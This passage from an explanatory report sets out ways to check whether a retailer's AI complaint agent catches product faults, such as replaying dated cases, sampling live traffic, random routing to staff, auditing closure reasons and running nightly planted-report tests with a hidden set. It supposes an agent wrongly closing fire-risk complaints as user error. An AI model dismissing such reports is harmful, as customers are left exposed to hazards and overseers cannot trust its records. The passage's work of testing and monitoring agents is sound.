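Each true case needs a date, because only reports from before a company or regulator recognised the fault can test early detection. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) uses EU product information to date 110,823 drug-reaction pairs, 28,289 of which were added to that information after the drug's approval. The dates are those of the formal updates, and regulators may have detected the signal several months earlier, so an alarm three months before an update might be no improvement. The retailer should date a fault from the first internal email about it, if it can find one, instead of from the recall.

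Testing a system only on familiar faults also makes it look faster than it is. In *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015) followed six drugs after their US launch. The standard ratios took two to 10 months to detect reactions that were already known, and 19 to 44 months to detect unknown ones. A replay should therefore include faults that surprised the retailer at the time.

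The retailer can replay only what it is allowed to keep and share. Old complaints contain personal data, and if an outside supplier runs the agent, the retailer may need to remove identifying details before sending the complaints to the supplier.

### Checks on live traffic

Live checks show how well the system handles this month's customers. According to RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI*, the CIOMS report on AI in drug safety recommends basing the amount of human oversight on risk. The retailer might therefore check a larger share of complaints about heaters than about cushions.

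In a parallel review, people code a sample of the messages the agent handled, without seeing its answers. A random 10% sample would include about 52 reports of hot plugs, two of them about the heater. Reviewing it would take about 330 hours a quarter at two minutes a message. The retailer would use that time better by taking more of the sample from messages about products that can start fires. More employees would read private messages, so the retailer should hide names. Reviewers also need a way to act immediately if they find a report of a melted plug that the agent has closed.

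The retailer can send a random 10% of customers to human staff from the start, because reviewing the agent's conversations can't show what customers would have told a person. Suppose staff record 52 hot plugs in 10,000 complaints and the agent records 300 in 90,000, or 33 per 10,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The comparison works for hot plugs in general, but not for one heater with 20 complaints, since there is a 12% chance that none of them would go to staff. Customers who ask to switch should still count in their original group, because those who switch may have the most to report.

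Random assignment can harm customers if one group waits longer or gets worse advice. The retailer should exclude reports of fire, shock or injury from random assignment, and stop the trial if either group is clearly worse off.

Targeted audits of closure reasons take less work. Suppose the agent has closed 14 of the heater's 20 hot-plug complaints as user error, but only 100 of the 500 complaints about other products. If the true rate of user error were 20% for every product, 14 or more out of 20 would happen about twice in a million times. An auditor should read all 14 complaints and phone some of the customers, but only when the answer could change the decision, because an unexpected call about a closed complaint may worry or annoy people. This check can't find complaints that the agent never recorded.

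The retailer should repeat the planted-cluster test after every model update, including unannounced ones. When Fezzi repeated an experiment within about a week, Google was answering requests for one Gemini model with a newer one, and the score on the same trials rose from 0.815 to 0.868. Running a small set of planted reports every night would reveal such a change by morning. Each set needs several runs, because some models give very different answers to the same input. In six identical runs on 150 trials, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of the trials. The nightly set can use only invented reports, so it needs no customer data. Designers may tune the agent to pass if the same faults stay in the set for long, so the retailer should keep a second set that they never see.
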